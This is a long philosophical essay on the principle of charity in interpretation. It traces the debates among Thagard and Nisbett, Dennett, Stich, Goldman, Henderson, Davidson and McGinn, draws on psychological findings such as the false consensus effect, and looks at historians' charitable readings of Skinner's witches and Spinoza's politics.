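Thagard and Nisbett complained that philosophers who recommended charity seldom said how much of it they wanted. They distinguished five levels:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give any special preference to the view that they are irrational.
3. Do not judge people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they break the rules.
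4. Judge people irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never judge people irrational.

They accepted the third level because they thought the first two were too weak to be helpful and the last two would stop psychologists from discovering how people actually think. At the third level, an interpreter can say that most of the students were wrong about Linda, because there is a well-supported account of what the students did, which was to judge probability by resemblance.

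One of their examples is a sentence in which Hegel says that a moving thing is, at the same moment, "here and not here". A translator who followed Quine's advice would suspect that "and" or "not" was a mistranslation. But German speakers, including Hegel, use these words in the ordinary way on countless other occasions, so the translation is secure. Hegel also had a reason to contradict himself. He thought Zeno's paradoxes showed that motion is contradictory, and he wanted to reject the rule against contradictions, so a translator who made the sentence consistent would remove his point.

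Thagard and Nisbett found the case for charity stronger for choices, because some unknown desire can justify almost anything a person does. A man who keeps making bad bets, for example, may be betting for fun rather than money. But they wanted some evidence that he enjoys betting before they accepted this explanation.

They also rejected Davidson's claim that people are generally right about what causes their own emotions and actions. In 1977 Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had reported asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Davidson could fairly say that people are right about the causes of their actions in more ordinary cases, as when they go to the kitchen because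 they are thirsty. But experiments can show when people are right, so an interpreter doesn't need to decide this in advance.

Thagard and Nisbett argued that calling other people irrational need not be arrogant, because people's equal rights don't depend on how well they reason, any more than on how tall they are. They thought that assuming people are rational could do more harm. For example, a man might vote against a flood barrier because there has been no flood for ten years. If his neighbours are certain that he reasons well, they may conclude that he doesn't care who drowns. They would judge him less harshly if they realised that he was inferring too much from those ten years.

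The third level is close to the principle of humanity, since both let an interpreter attribute an error that she can explain. But Thagard and Nisbett asked for evidence about how people think, whereas Grandy's interpreter relies mainly on imagining herself in the other person's place.

### What one ought to believe and what we would believe

Dennett had held since *Intentional Systems* (1971) that we assume a creature has the beliefs it ought to have. In 1987 he contrasted this normative principle with a projective one, under which the interpreter attributes the beliefs she thinks she would have in the creature's circumstances. He placed Grandy and Stich on the projective side and himself on the normative side.

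The two principles can lead to different attributions in the selection task. Someone who understands the rule about circles ought to believe that he must see cards A and D. An interpreter who got the puzzle wrong herself will expect him to believe that he must see A and C, and she will usually be right about what he believes.

Dennett knew that people fall short of ideal rationality, and he thought that when they do, there may be no exact truth about what they believe. He and Stich argued about a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents. Dennett thought there might be no answer to whether the boy believes that 25 minus 12 is 11, that he has handed over 13 cents, or that the price is 14 cents. He thought that to explain the mistake we would have to look at how the boy's brain does sums. He also observed that psychologists look for situations in which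 people fail. Their experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well people reason, just as an eye test made up entirely of optical illusions would be a poor guide to how well people see.

Stich replied that it is often clear what a mistaken person believes. The people who chose cards A and C understood the question, believed they had to see those two cards, and defended their choice. Even with the boy, we can often find out where he went wrong by asking him the price and watching him count the coins again.

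Stich also considered an argument he found suggested in Dennett's work, that natural selection would have made us rational because animals with true beliefs survive better. He answered by citing experiments in which John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one such experience the rats avoided that flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. If rats in the wild usually fall ill from infections that have nothing to do with food, most of these aversions are mistaken. Natural selection could still favour them, because a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food and may die if it eats a poisonous one. For the same reason, it could favour ways of thinking that are usually wrong.

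In place of Dennett's account, Stich proposed that when we describe someone's beliefs, we assume the person is like us in the relevant ways. This explains why we can easily describe people's mistakes about the cards, since we can imagine making them ourselves. It also explains why we suspect a translation that makes someone say "It is raining and it is not raining", since we can't imagine believing that. Dennett's principle explains why we suspect the translation, but it has trouble explaining why we can describe the card mistakes so easily.

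Stich came to worry that, as a result, whether we can attribute a belief to someone depends on how much they resemble us. In a 1983 book, he described Mrs. T, who had been shocked as a young woman by the assassination of President McKinley. In old age she lost much of her memory. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she said that he was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Stich thought that she became less and less like us until we could no longer say that she believed McKinley was assassinated. But likeness comes in degrees, and it depends on who is making the comparison. An interpreter whose own beliefs were as disconnected as hers might find her easy to understand.

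If a person's beliefs depend on her likeness to an interpreter, two interpreters with different minds could attribute different beliefs to her and both be right. Stich concluded that a science of the mind should not rely on such attributions. In 1990 he used this point against Davidson. He argued that we may be unable to attribute beliefs to a creature that reasons very differently from us, but that this may show only that the creature is unlike us, not that it has no mind worth the name.

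The worry is serious for anyone who defines belief by similarity to the interpreter, but not for someone who only uses similarity to find out what people believe. Lewis compared people with human beings in general, which makes the standard vary less between interpreters but doesn't explain why human beings should be the standard for every creature.

### Goldman on simulation

In "Interpretation Psychologized" (1989), Alvin Goldman asked how ordinary people actually work out what others think. He doubted that they do it by assuming that others are rational. He imagined a friend, Hannah, who has just finished writing a book. She is confident of every sentence in it, but she also believes that at least one is false, because everyone makes mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet people have no difficulty understanding her.

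Goldman's own view was that people simulate each other. An interpreter pretends to have the other person's beliefs and desires, lets her mind work on them as it normally would, and attributes the result to the other person. He illustrated this with another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and had left five minutes earlier. When asked who would be more upset, 96% of people said Mr Tees. Goldman found it hard to believe that they had all learned a law about missed flights. He thought it more likely that they imagined being each man and noticed how they felt.

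Dennett had objected to this idea some years earlier. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines will depend on how much he knows about bridges, so he still needs a theory. Goldman answered that pretending to be another person is different, because I can predict a neighbour's decision without a theory of decisions, so long as we make decisions in the same way and I start with the right beliefs and desires. Similarly, I can find out whether a cake will burn in a neighbour's oven by baking the same cake in my own oven of the same make, without a theory of baking.

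If Goldman is right, Grandy's principle describes something people do naturally. The airport example doesn't prove that he is, since most adults have heard many complaints about near misses and could have learned from them that a near miss is more upsetting. Even if he is right, people may not simulate each other accurately.

A more recent study shows how readily people expect others to think as they do. In *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024) gave 232 people short dialogues containing weak arguments. Some rated how convinced they were themselves, from 0 to 100, and others rated how convinced a person in the dialogue should be. The average ratings were 46 and 47.

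In their second study, 100 British participants rated two politicians, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, and then guessed how a loyal supporter of each would rate him. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave Sunak 0.24 for trustworthiness and guessed that his supporters would give him 0.76. They also expected the supporters to think better of a policy he had endorsed, by about as much as this extra trust would justify. The participants attributed different beliefs to the supporters but assumed that they reasoned from those beliefs in the same way, as Goldman's simulator does. Madsen and colleagues call this a principle of charity, though it is nearer to the principle of humanity. They didn't ask any actual supporters of Sunak, so we don't know whether the guesses were right.

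### False consensus

There is much better evidence about whether such guesses are right. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House had Stanford students read short stories, estimate how many of their fellow students would make a certain choice, and say what they would choose themselves. In one story, a man asks a shopper whether she likes the supermarket, reveals that he has filmed her answer, and asks her to let him use it in a commercial.

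The researchers then tested a real choice by asking 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that said either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". After deciding, each student estimated how many others would agree.

| Choice | Students who made this choice | Average estimate by those who made it | Average estimate by those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the film (story) | 66% | 76% | 57% |
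| Pay a speeding fine rather than contest it (story) | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Write a term paper alone rather than in a group (story) | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real) | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Wear "Repent" (real) | 50% | 64% | 23% |

In every row, the students who made a choice thought it was more common than the other students did. They didn't always overestimate how many people agreed with them, since the students who wore "Eat at Joe's" guessed too low. As *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* explains, the effect is a difference between the two groups' estimates, so a person can show it without thinking that most people agree with her.

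Ross and colleagues also asked the students to judge the characters of two people who had supposedly taken part before them, one of whom had worn the sign and one of whom had refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the person who wore it than about the person who refused, while students who had agreed to wear it drew about equally strong conclusions about both. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity may therefore look for something peculiar in a person's history to explain a belief that seems peculiar only to the interpreter.

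Later research has supported the false consensus effect. In 2018, *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 well-known psychological studies with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the studies clearly reproduced the original effect, and false consensus was among those that did so strongly. Among 7,205 people who read the supermarket story, those who would sign estimated on average that 69% of others would sign, while those who would refuse estimated that 43% would. The speeding fine produced a similar gap, of 72% to 49%. According to Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, a study published in 2024 found that lobbyists and journalists, whose work depends on knowing what the public thinks, attributed views to the public that resembled their own.

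It isn't always a mistake to use oneself as evidence, however. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a person who knows nothing else about a group does know how one member of it would choose. Suppose she begins by thinking that every possible percentage is equally likely, and then observes n people, of whom k choose to wear the sign. Her best estimate of the proportion who would wear it is

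(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If she has observed only herself, she should estimate that 2/3 of students would wear the sign if she would, and 1/3 if she wouldn't. These figures are close to the average estimates for the real signs, which were 62% and 33%. But most people know more than this about their fellow students. Even when people also learn how several strangers have chosen, they give their own choice too much weight.

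The experiments don't show that Grandy's principle usually fails. The students had to guess the choices of strangers they knew nothing particular about. Someone interpreting Ana knows that Ana never heard about the change of day. Knowledge of this kind leaves the interpreter much less to infer from how she herself would think. But she will still have to infer something that way, and she is likely to be too confident that Ana would think the same.

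### Henderson and the errors psychology predicts

The American philosopher David Henderson proposed a way to correct for this in a series of papers from 1987 and a book, *Interpretation and Explanation in the Human Sciences* (1993). He argued that the beliefs an interpreter attributes to people need to be explicable, meaning that psychology and the other human sciences should be able to explain how people in that situation came to have them. The beliefs don't have to be true or reasonable, and the interpreter doesn't have to be able to imagine having them.

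Henderson still recommended charity at the start of interpretation, when an interpreter knows too little about the speakers to predict their errors. Once she knows more, on his view, she should use explicability instead. Charity is then only a rough guide to what she could expect people to believe anyway.

So an error can count in favour of a translation. Suppose a linguist has tentatively worked out the words for "and" and "more likely" in a new language. She describes a quiet, dreamy young man to some speakers, and they tell her that he is more likely to be a fisherman and a poet than to be a fisherman. If she is looking for a translation that makes their statements true, she has some reason to doubt this one. But if she knows about the Linda experiment, she should expect this answer, and she has a little more reason to trust her translation.

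Stich describes another experiment that supports the same point about a single person. Psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and told some of them that they were doing very well. Afterwards the psychologists explained that they had decided on the praise in advance, and even showed people the instructions for giving it. Those who had been praised still rated their ability more highly than others did. Suppose one of them then says, "I'm good at this." An interpreter who knows about the experiment will take her at her word, but one who asks what she ought to believe may think she is joking.

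Henderson's approach also helps with the Azande, who treated ringworm with fowl droppings and epilepsy with the burnt skull of a bush monkey. Nisbett and Lee Ross, in a passage that Stich quotes, suggest that the Azande chose these remedies because fowl droppings look like ringworm and the monkey's jerky movements look like a fit. People everywhere expect causes to resemble their effects, so the belief is easy to explain even if the remedies never cured anyone. A charitable visitor might guess instead that the Azande had found by trial and error that the remedies worked.

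The best reason to replace the principle of humanity with explicability comes from people whose minds work very unusually. After a stroke, some patients with a paralysed left arm insist that they can move it. Hardly anyone can imagine believing this about an arm that plainly isn't moving, so an interpreter who relies on imagination may decide that the patient is lying or using words strangely. A neurologist who has seen the same thing in many patients with similar brain damage will accept that the patient believes it.

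But psychologists have to interpret people before they can discover their errors. Tversky and Kahneman could conclude that people misjudge probabilities only because they were fairly sure what the students meant by "bank teller", and they became surer by considering how else someone might read the question and rewording it. Radical interpretation therefore has to begin without a list of common errors, so explicability can't be its only standard.

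Explicability can also be too lenient a standard, since a psychologist with enough theories can explain almost any belief. Vera's denial is easy to explain whether she is sincere or lying. Research on parents could show an interpreter how common each reaction is, and might correct his impression that every parent would react as he would. To decide whether Vera is lying, he would still have to consider what she had seen, what she stood to lose, and how the film looked to someone who had known the boy all his life.

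## 1983–2001: Davidson's revised charity and the possibility of massive error

Psychologists treated how often people are right as an open question, but Davidson thought philosophy could settle part of it in advance. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), he argued that nobody could be mostly wrong about the world. Around the same time, his descriptions of charity began to sound much more like the principle of humanity.

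### Coherence and correspondence

In the papers collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) no longer treats charity as a single rule about agreement. In 1991 he divided it into two principles. Under the principle of coherence, an interpreter looks for some logical consistency in the speaker's thoughts. Under the principle of correspondence, she assumes the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that she would in similar circumstances.

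A story in Ankara University's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* shows how the principles of correspondence and coherence work together. A lost traveller watches a band of hunters whose language she doesn't know. They suddenly turn pale, shout "Flarg!" and climb the nearest trees, and she sees a hippopotamus charging at them. For the rest of the day they say "flarg" whenever a hippo is in view and at no other time. She applies the principle of correspondence when she takes the word to mean a hippo, because that is what she would have been shouting about. She also decides that the hunters think they are safe in the trees, so she follows the principle of coherence and doesn't attribute to them the belief that trees are deadly to touch.

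Later the hunters see a starving young elephant in the distance. Someone has cut off its ears and trunk, so it looks like a hippo, and the hunters shout "Flarg!" and climb the trees again. The traveller knows it is an elephant. She could make the hunters right by deciding that "flarg" means "hippo, or elephant that looks like one", but it is more sensible to conclude that they have made an understandable mistake.

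Davidson could agree, since he wrote in 1983 that an interpreter can't deal with error one sentence at a time. He thought she should make the speaker "as intelligible as possible" overall and accept mistakes where she can best explain them.

Davidson presented this as what he had meant all along. In the introduction to a 1984 collection of his essays, he wrote that understanding depends on "the right sort of agreement". He later told the philosopher Ernest Lepore in an interview that "charity" was a "misnomer", and he sometimes called the principle "rational accommodation" instead.

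### Why beliefs must be mostly true

Davidson wanted to answer the sceptic, who doubts that we know anything about the world outside our minds. Any one of our beliefs might be false, so the sceptic asks why they couldn't all be false. Davidson thought this was bad reasoning. Any runner in a race may lose, for example, but they can't all lose. Davidson still needed to show why beliefs can't all be false.

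His reason was that what a belief is about depends on what causes it. Quine had tied the meaning of simple sentences to the stimulation of the speaker's senses. Davidson objected that the same stimulation could occur in a completely different world, so a speaker might accept all the same sentences and be wrong about nearly everything. He instead tied their meaning to the objects themselves, so that "Gavagai!" is about the rabbit, not the light reaching the speaker's eyes.

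The argument of 1983 goes roughly like this:

1. An interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and believes from the circumstances that cause him to accept sentences.
2. In the simplest cases, she must take a sentence to be about whatever regularly causes him to accept it.
3. She will therefore find him mostly right, as far as she can judge.
4. A fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what he means and believes.
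5. An interpreter who knew everything about the world would use the same method, so she would also find him mostly right.
6. Since she is never wrong about the world, he really is mostly right.

Davidson introduced the omniscient interpreter because an ordinary interpreter may share the speaker's errors, as when she and Kurt both mistake water from a neighbour's hose for rain. An omniscient interpreter would know about the hose and would count Kurt wrong that morning. But she would still have to decide what "Es regnet" means. Since rain usually causes Kurt to accept the sentence, she would take it to mean that it is raining, and would find him right on most other days. If she then interpreted the ordinary interpreter, she would find that interpreter mostly right too. Kurt and the ordinary interpreter could therefore share some errors but couldn't both be wrong about everything.

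Davidson also thought that people could use this argument to reassure themselves. Anyone who wonders whether her beliefs are true must know what a belief is, and if she thinks about what determines the content of a belief, she will see that beliefs are by nature mostly true.

### Where the critics break the argument

Barry Stroud objected in 1999 that Davidson had conflated two claims, that no interpreter can correctly attribute to a speaker beliefs that the interpreter considers mostly false, and that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. Sosa (2003) explains in *Davidson's Epistemology* that the first claim doesn't imply the second, because an interpreter may be mistaken about what causes a speaker's statements.

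Stroud thought the modest claim was enough to stop the sceptic. Nobody can consistently think, "I believe it is raining, and it isn't." Similarly, nobody can look through her own beliefs and find that most of them are false, so she needn't take that possibility seriously. Sosa replied with an analogy. If a man writes down 2, 5, 7, 3 and 8, none of those numbers could have been greater than ten, but he could have written down one that was. In the same way, even if I can't coherently suppose that any particular belief of mine is false, I can still suppose that I might have been badly wrong. Sosa seems right, so Davidson needs the bold claim.

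Davidson's omniscient interpreter was supposed to show that massive error is impossible. Edward (2026) reviews criticisms and defences of the argument in *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*. In "Davidson's Theism?" (1985), Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton argued that the interpreter must actually exist for the argument to work. Anthony Brueckner replied that she need only exist in some possible world and know everything about every world, including ours. Steven Reynolds imagined a world almost identical to ours, except that she is in it. He argued that our beliefs would be mostly true there and, since the two worlds hardly differ, must be mostly true here too. This is a good answer to Foley and Fumerton, because an interpreter who only observed the world would not change facts such as whether it was raining.

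Kirk Ludwig pointed out that a sceptic can accept everything Davidson says about interpretation but deny that an omniscient interpreter is possible. If people were wrong about most things, a being who knew everything would share too few of their beliefs to interpret them. Tim Crane and Vladimír Svoboda also noticed that if the interpreter has to learn what you believe by interpreting you, she doesn't yet know everything. They tried to repair the idea by supposing that she starts out knowing only the physical facts, as Lewis's interpreter of Karl does, but they thought Davidson would then have trouble explaining what her own beliefs were.

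Even if an omniscient interpreter is possible, she helps Davidson only if she has to use his method. Suppose she knows that someone has deceived a man all his life. She might reasonably interpret his words as being about the things he thinks are there, and conclude that he is nearly always wrong. Davidson has to call this a misinterpretation, and her omniscience gives him no extra reason to do so.

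Davidson eventually gave up the omniscient interpreter. In a reply to A. C. Genova that Sosa quotes, he regretted introducing her and wrote that if the case could be made with her, it could be made "without, and better". Without her, the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that our simplest beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them.

This claim has its own difficulty, because every belief has many causes. When a child learns the word "cow", a cow reflects light onto her retina, which sends signals to her brain. Davidson explained why the word is about the cow by comparing learning to triangulation, in which a surveyor locates a distant point by sighting it from two places. The child and her teacher both react to the cow, and each notices the other's reaction. They have different retinas, but their reactions have a common cause, the cow. He concluded that a creature that had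 never communicated with anyone would have no thoughts.

Sosa doubted that people can acquire a concept only through contact with the things it applies to. Most of us learned to say "Fire!" by encountering fires, but someone could in principle be born ready to say it on seeing one. She might then understand what fire is without ever having been near one. Davidson could reply, probably correctly, that human beings don't learn to talk this way. But his argument would then rest on facts about human beings, which are not enough to support a claim about what every possible believer must be like. He conceded to Genova that the argument depended partly on "a view of the way people are".

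### A brain that talks about red things

In 1986, McGinn gave the example of a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat and stimulate with electrodes. In Siantonas's account, a device presumably turns some of the brain's activity into speech, and from time to time the brain says, "There is a round red thing before me." There never is one, but each time an electrode is sending a certain voltage into the brain's occipital lobe, which handles vision.

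An interpreter using Davidson's method would conclude that the brain's sentence "There is a round red thing before me" is true if and only if the electrode is sending a particular voltage, and on this interpretation the brain is right every time.

McGinn meant this as an objection, but Davidson accepted something close to it. In 1990 he endorsed an argument that a brain in a vat can't be radically deceived for long. He wrote that if something systematically causes the brain's experiences, its thoughts are about that thing, and that if nothing does, it has no thoughts to be mistaken about.

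McGinn found the electrode interpretation incredible. He asked readers to imagine that the brain has a twin who lives an ordinary life and whose neurons fire in exactly the same pattern. When the twin looks at a tomato and says, "There is a round red thing before me," she is thinking about something round and red. According to Davidson's method, the brain in the vat is in the same physical state but is thinking about a voltage. McGinn accepted that people's thoughts depend partly on their surroundings, but he didn't believe the state of the brain could matter so little.

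McGinn proposed that the interpreter should start with the brain's experience. If she knows enough about its perceptual system, she can tell that it is having the kind of experience people have when they see something round and red. He thought such experiences were enough to give the brain the concepts of redness and roundness. She then assumes that the brain trusts its experience, rather than thinking that it is dreaming. It follows that the brain believes there is a round red thing in front of it, and that this belief is false.

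Davidson and McGinn disagreed partly about what experience does. Davidson thought a sensation was just one step in the process by which a tomato causes a belief about a tomato. In 2001 he regretted having given the impression that perception played no part in our beliefs about the world, but he still denied that sensations were evidence for those beliefs. If he is right, the brain's experience can't determine what its beliefs are about. McGinn thought experience gave the brain its simplest concepts, whatever had caused the experience.

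Davidson has to accept that the brain has many true beliefs about electrodes, although it has never heard of electricity. He can reply that "voltage" is the interpreter's word and that the brain thinks of the same thing in some other way. But the computer that controls the electrode and the technician who wrote the program are also regular causes, so the brain's beliefs might be about them instead. In the case of the child and the cow, Davidson could appeal to a shared reaction, but the brain has nobody to share its reactions with. If it has been alone in the vat all its life, his later view seems to imply that it has no thoughts. He would then have to say that a thinking person could have an exact physical twin that wasn't thinking.

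McGinn has to explain why the brain's experience is of something round and red when nothing round or red has ever caused it. He could borrow Lewis's comparison with the faulty calculator and say that the brain is experiencing redness because it is in a state that red things normally cause in human beings. This explanation works for a single human brain, but not for a species that had always lived in vats.

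McGinn also has to give up interpretationism. He allowed that someone could systematically distrust his own experience, and said only that nobody could interpret such a person. If so, a person can have beliefs that no interpreter can discover.

Whether a case supports McGinn against Davidson depends on the victim's history. Sosa describes a woman whose brain came under someone else's control overnight. When she wakes and thinks that she is in her bedroom, she is wrong. Davidson can agree, because she learned the word "bedroom" from real bedrooms. Sosa concludes that even if Davidson's argument shows that people are right in general, it can't assure me that I am right about where I am this morning. It is also hard for Davidson to say when the woman's words will stop being about bedrooms, if they will one day be about the machinery.

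### Is revised charity humanity under another name?

Fitzgerald (2008), in *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language*, argues that Grandy's criticisms succeed against the principle Grandy found in Quine but not against the one Davidson developed. Fitzgerald is right about Davidson, at least in the martini case. If the interpreter had walked into the party with Paul, she would have responded to the man in front of her. By the principle of correspondence, she will therefore take Paul to be talking about that man, and she can easily explain Paul's mistake.

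The case is less clearly a problem for Quine. He wanted translators to protect what was obvious, and it isn't obvious from looking at a man with a drink whether he is a philosopher. So Quine's advice gives a translator no strong reason to choose the man in the garden.

Davidson avoids Grandy's objection largely by doing what Grandy recommended. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's interpreter as imagining herself in the speaker's position and using whatever she knows about his history and psychology. Grandy could have described his own interpreter in nearly the same words. In a late passage quoted in Lander University's *The Principle of Charity*, Davidson wrote that we have to see other people as "much like ourselves", though he meant similarly coherent and similarly correct.

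As practical advice on interpreting ordinary people, the revised principle of charity is very close to the principle of humanity. But Davidson kept a preference for truth that Grandy didn't share. In 1983 he still recommended interpreting what a speaker accepts "as true when we can", and he described the errors an interpreter attributes to the speaker as a "necessary cost" of finding the speaker right about other things.

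This preference could affect what the traveller decides about the hunters. Suppose many elephants in the area have lost their ears and trunks, and no hunter ever gets close enough to notice. "Flarg" might mean "hippo", or it might mean "animal that looks like a hippo from a distance". What the hunters say and do fits both meanings. Davidson gives the traveller a reason to prefer the second, because it makes the hunters right more often. She may have better reasons to prefer the first, such as people's tendency to name kinds of animal rather than how animals look from a distance. Under the principle of humanity, she considers only those other reasons, since she would also have mistaken the elephants for hippos.

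The two standards also treat logical mistakes differently. Davidson didn't expect anyone to be perfectly consistent, but his interpreter looks for as much consistency as she can reasonably find. An interpreter who follows Grandy should expect other people to be inconsistent in the ways that she is. If she once thought that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, she will expect others to think so too, and won't conclude that she has mistranslated them when they do.

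Davidson's and Grandy's principles differ most over how wrong a person can be. Davidson held that our general picture of the world can't be mistaken, whereas Grandy's principle allows any amount of error, provided that we would be just as wrong in the same position. This hardly matters in ordinary life, because even the boy whose family lies to him about the outside world is right about his house and garden. It could matter for a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, although Grandy's principle doesn't give a clear answer there. If we ask what we would believe if our own brains received the same signals, we will agree with McGinn that the brain is wrong about nearly everything. But red things usually cause our beliefs about red things, and on the electrode interpretation the brain resembles us because its beliefs are also about their causes. Grandy didn't say which of these two similarities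 should count for more.

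## Since 1988: Reading past philosophers as agreeing with us

Unlike Kurt's interpreter, historians of philosophy can't ask the person they are interpreting what he meant. They usually know the author's language well, so they aren't radical interpreters, but they face a similar choice when a philosopher they admire writes something that seems false. They can look for a more plausible meaning, or accept that he believed it and try to find out why.

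In a 1988 volume of essays about the historian Quentin Skinner, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asked whether historians can explain past beliefs without taking a position on whether those beliefs were true. Skinner thought they could and should.

### Witches in Languedoc

Skinner (2010), in *Truth and Explanation in History*, mentions some beliefs he considers plainly false, such as Thomas Aquinas's belief that the sun goes round the earth and John Locke's belief that we might hope to watch stones grow. Skinner argues that their falsity doesn't show that Aquinas or Locke reasoned badly.

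Skinner was opposing a view he found in Macdonald and Pettit, and in Hollis, Lukes and Taylor. On this view, a true belief needs no further explanation, but if a belief is obviously false, a historian should look for the social or psychological pressure that stopped people from seeing their mistake. Skinner replied that true beliefs need explaining too, because people often accept them for reasons unconnected with their truth, such as trust in whoever told them. People can also arrive at false beliefs by reasoning well.

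His main example was Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie's *The Peasants of Languedoc*, a classic study of southern France. Le Roy Ladurie called the spread of belief in witches during the Reformation "mass delirium" and asked what had gone wrong with the peasants' thinking. He suggested that they had lost the spiritual help of their priests, and that after the social upheavals failed, their wish for a better life turned into fantasies about the witches' Sabbath.

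Skinner offered a simpler possibility, that the peasants may have believed, like nearly everyone in sixteenth-century Europe, that the Bible was the word of God. The Bible mentions witches and forbids people to let them live, so for such a believer, denying that witches existed would have meant doubting God. Le Roy Ladurie never considered whether the peasants had reasoned this way, because he took the falsity of their belief in witches as proof that their reasoning had failed.

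A historian would still have to find out whether the peasants did reason like this. Skinner also wanted evidence that they cared whether their beliefs fitted together and had some support. The historian might conclude that it was entirely rational to believe in witches at the time, that it was rational only to think they might exist, or that there were no adequate grounds for the belief at all. But when Skinner calls a belief irrational, he means that it broke the rules for forming beliefs accepted in the believer's own community, not ours.

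This is much closer to the principle of humanity than to the principle of charity. Grandy's principle never implied the view that Skinner attacked. The sailor who has only sailed to an island against the wind is wrong about how far away it is, but his reasoning is not at fault.

*Once more on historical method* (2008) quotes Skinner's "golden rule", which is to begin by making people "appear as rational as possible", however bizarre their beliefs. If they seem to contradict themselves, the historian should first suspect a misunderstanding or a mistranslation, as Quine advised. Skinner and J. G. A. Pocock had also attacked what they called the "myth of coherence" in the history of ideas. Mark Bevir objected that historians ought to presume that a person's beliefs are coherent, because coherence limits which beliefs we can attribute to anyone. The golden rule suggests that Skinner could accept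 this presumption, as long as the historian is ready to give it up.

### When explaining a belief means judging it

In the introduction to *Visions of Politics*, his collected essays on method, Skinner says that the concept of truth is "irrelevant to the enterprise of explaining beliefs". He wanted historians to keep their own opinions out of their explanations, but he didn't expect them to forget those opinions. Answering Taylor in *Interpretation, rationality and truth*, Skinner (2012) says that forgetting them is impossible and that it would be unwise to try.

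Sometimes, though, a historian can't explain a belief without judging it. William Gilbert, an English physician who wrote about magnetism and electricity in 1600, denied that electrified objects ever repel anything. He tested them with chaff and paper, which tend to drop off. Gold leaf would probably have leapt away, because metals conduct electricity well. A historian who knows this can explain how a careful experimenter went wrong without thinking him irrational, but she has to use modern physics to see what his evidence lacked.

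Judging people only by their community's rules creates a similar problem. The Azande mostly followed their own rules for consulting the poison oracle. Evans-Pritchard also explained why they didn't notice that their magic was futile, a question he could ask only because he thought it was futile.

Skinner is right, however, that the truth of a belief isn't enough to explain it. Galileo looked at the moon through a telescope and concluded that it had mountains. A Jesuit professor who also looked through a telescope thought the dark patches came from differences in density inside the moon. The moon's rocky surface helped cause both beliefs, so it can't explain why the two men disagreed. To explain the disagreement, we have to know what else each man believed and which arguments he found convincing.

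Machielsen points out in *Bad Reasons* that historians of witchcraft tend to look for hidden motives behind belief in witches but not behind disbelief.

### Spinoza's national religion

When a philosopher they admire seems to have held an unacceptable belief, interpreters often argue that he didn't hold it. According to Melamed (2013), in *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza*, they reason that a great mind couldn't have believed anything as foolish as the literal meaning of his words, so he must have meant something else, perhaps even the opposite.

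One of Melamed's examples concerns tropes, which are particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one tomato. Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, thought that there was only one substance and that everything else was a "mode" of it. In 1984 Jonathan Bennett argued that Spinoza's modes couldn't be tropes, because tropes "are nonsense". By 2001 he had decided that tropes were "just fine", and he argued that the modes were tropes. Melamed asks why Bennett's new opinion of tropes should have changed what Spinoza meant in 1677.

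Bennett has a partial defence. If a theory is nonsense, that is some reason to doubt that a clever man held it, and showing that the theory is sensible removes that reason. But there are many sensible theories that Spinoza never thought of, so Bennett still needed evidence that he had thought of this one.

Edwin Curley and Gregory Walski defended a similar rule in 1999, that we shouldn't attribute very implausible views to great dead philosophers without "pretty strong textual evidence". They counted the view that ours is the only possible world as very implausible. Melamed answered that we shouldn't attribute any view to anyone without such evidence. This is too strict. Nietzsche apparently never wrote that London is north of Paris, but we can safely assume that he believed it, as Tom Stern remarks in *Some Third Thing* (2016).

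The assumption is safe because every educated European knew where London was. Philosophers have no such common knowledge about possible worlds, and Melamed says he has no intuition about them either way. Davidson's interpreter can assume that Kurt agrees with her about the rain because they can both see it, but our opinion about possible worlds tells us much less about Spinoza's.

Melamed's political examples show how far a charitable reading can depart from the text. The novelist and philosopher Rebecca Goldstein wrote that Spinoza "fundamentally insisted on the separation of church and state". But in his *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), Spinoza makes the sovereign the interpreter of religion. Without the sovereign's consent, nobody may choose ministers, set a church's doctrines, excommunicate anyone or preach in public. Spinoza allows that Christ's disciples preached without permission,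 but only because Christ had given them power over unclean spirits, and he adds that nobody should follow their example unless he can also perform miracles.

Spinoza's *Political Treatise*, unfinished at his death in 1677, proposed a national religion with large and magnificent temples. Only patricians or senators could perform its chief rites, including baptisms and weddings. Followers of other religions could build as many places of worship as they liked, as long as these were small, modest and some distance apart. The historian Jonathan Israel cites this passage as evidence that Spinoza supported religious toleration.

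People today usually take the separation of church and state to include keeping the government out of the churches, but Spinoza wanted the government to run a church. The softer interpretation is still understandable. The passage begins by saying that everyone should be free to say what he thinks, and Spinoza clearly wanted to stop the clergy from acting independently of the state. A reader who already believes in separation may take these points as the main point of the doctrine and the senators' duties as a detail.

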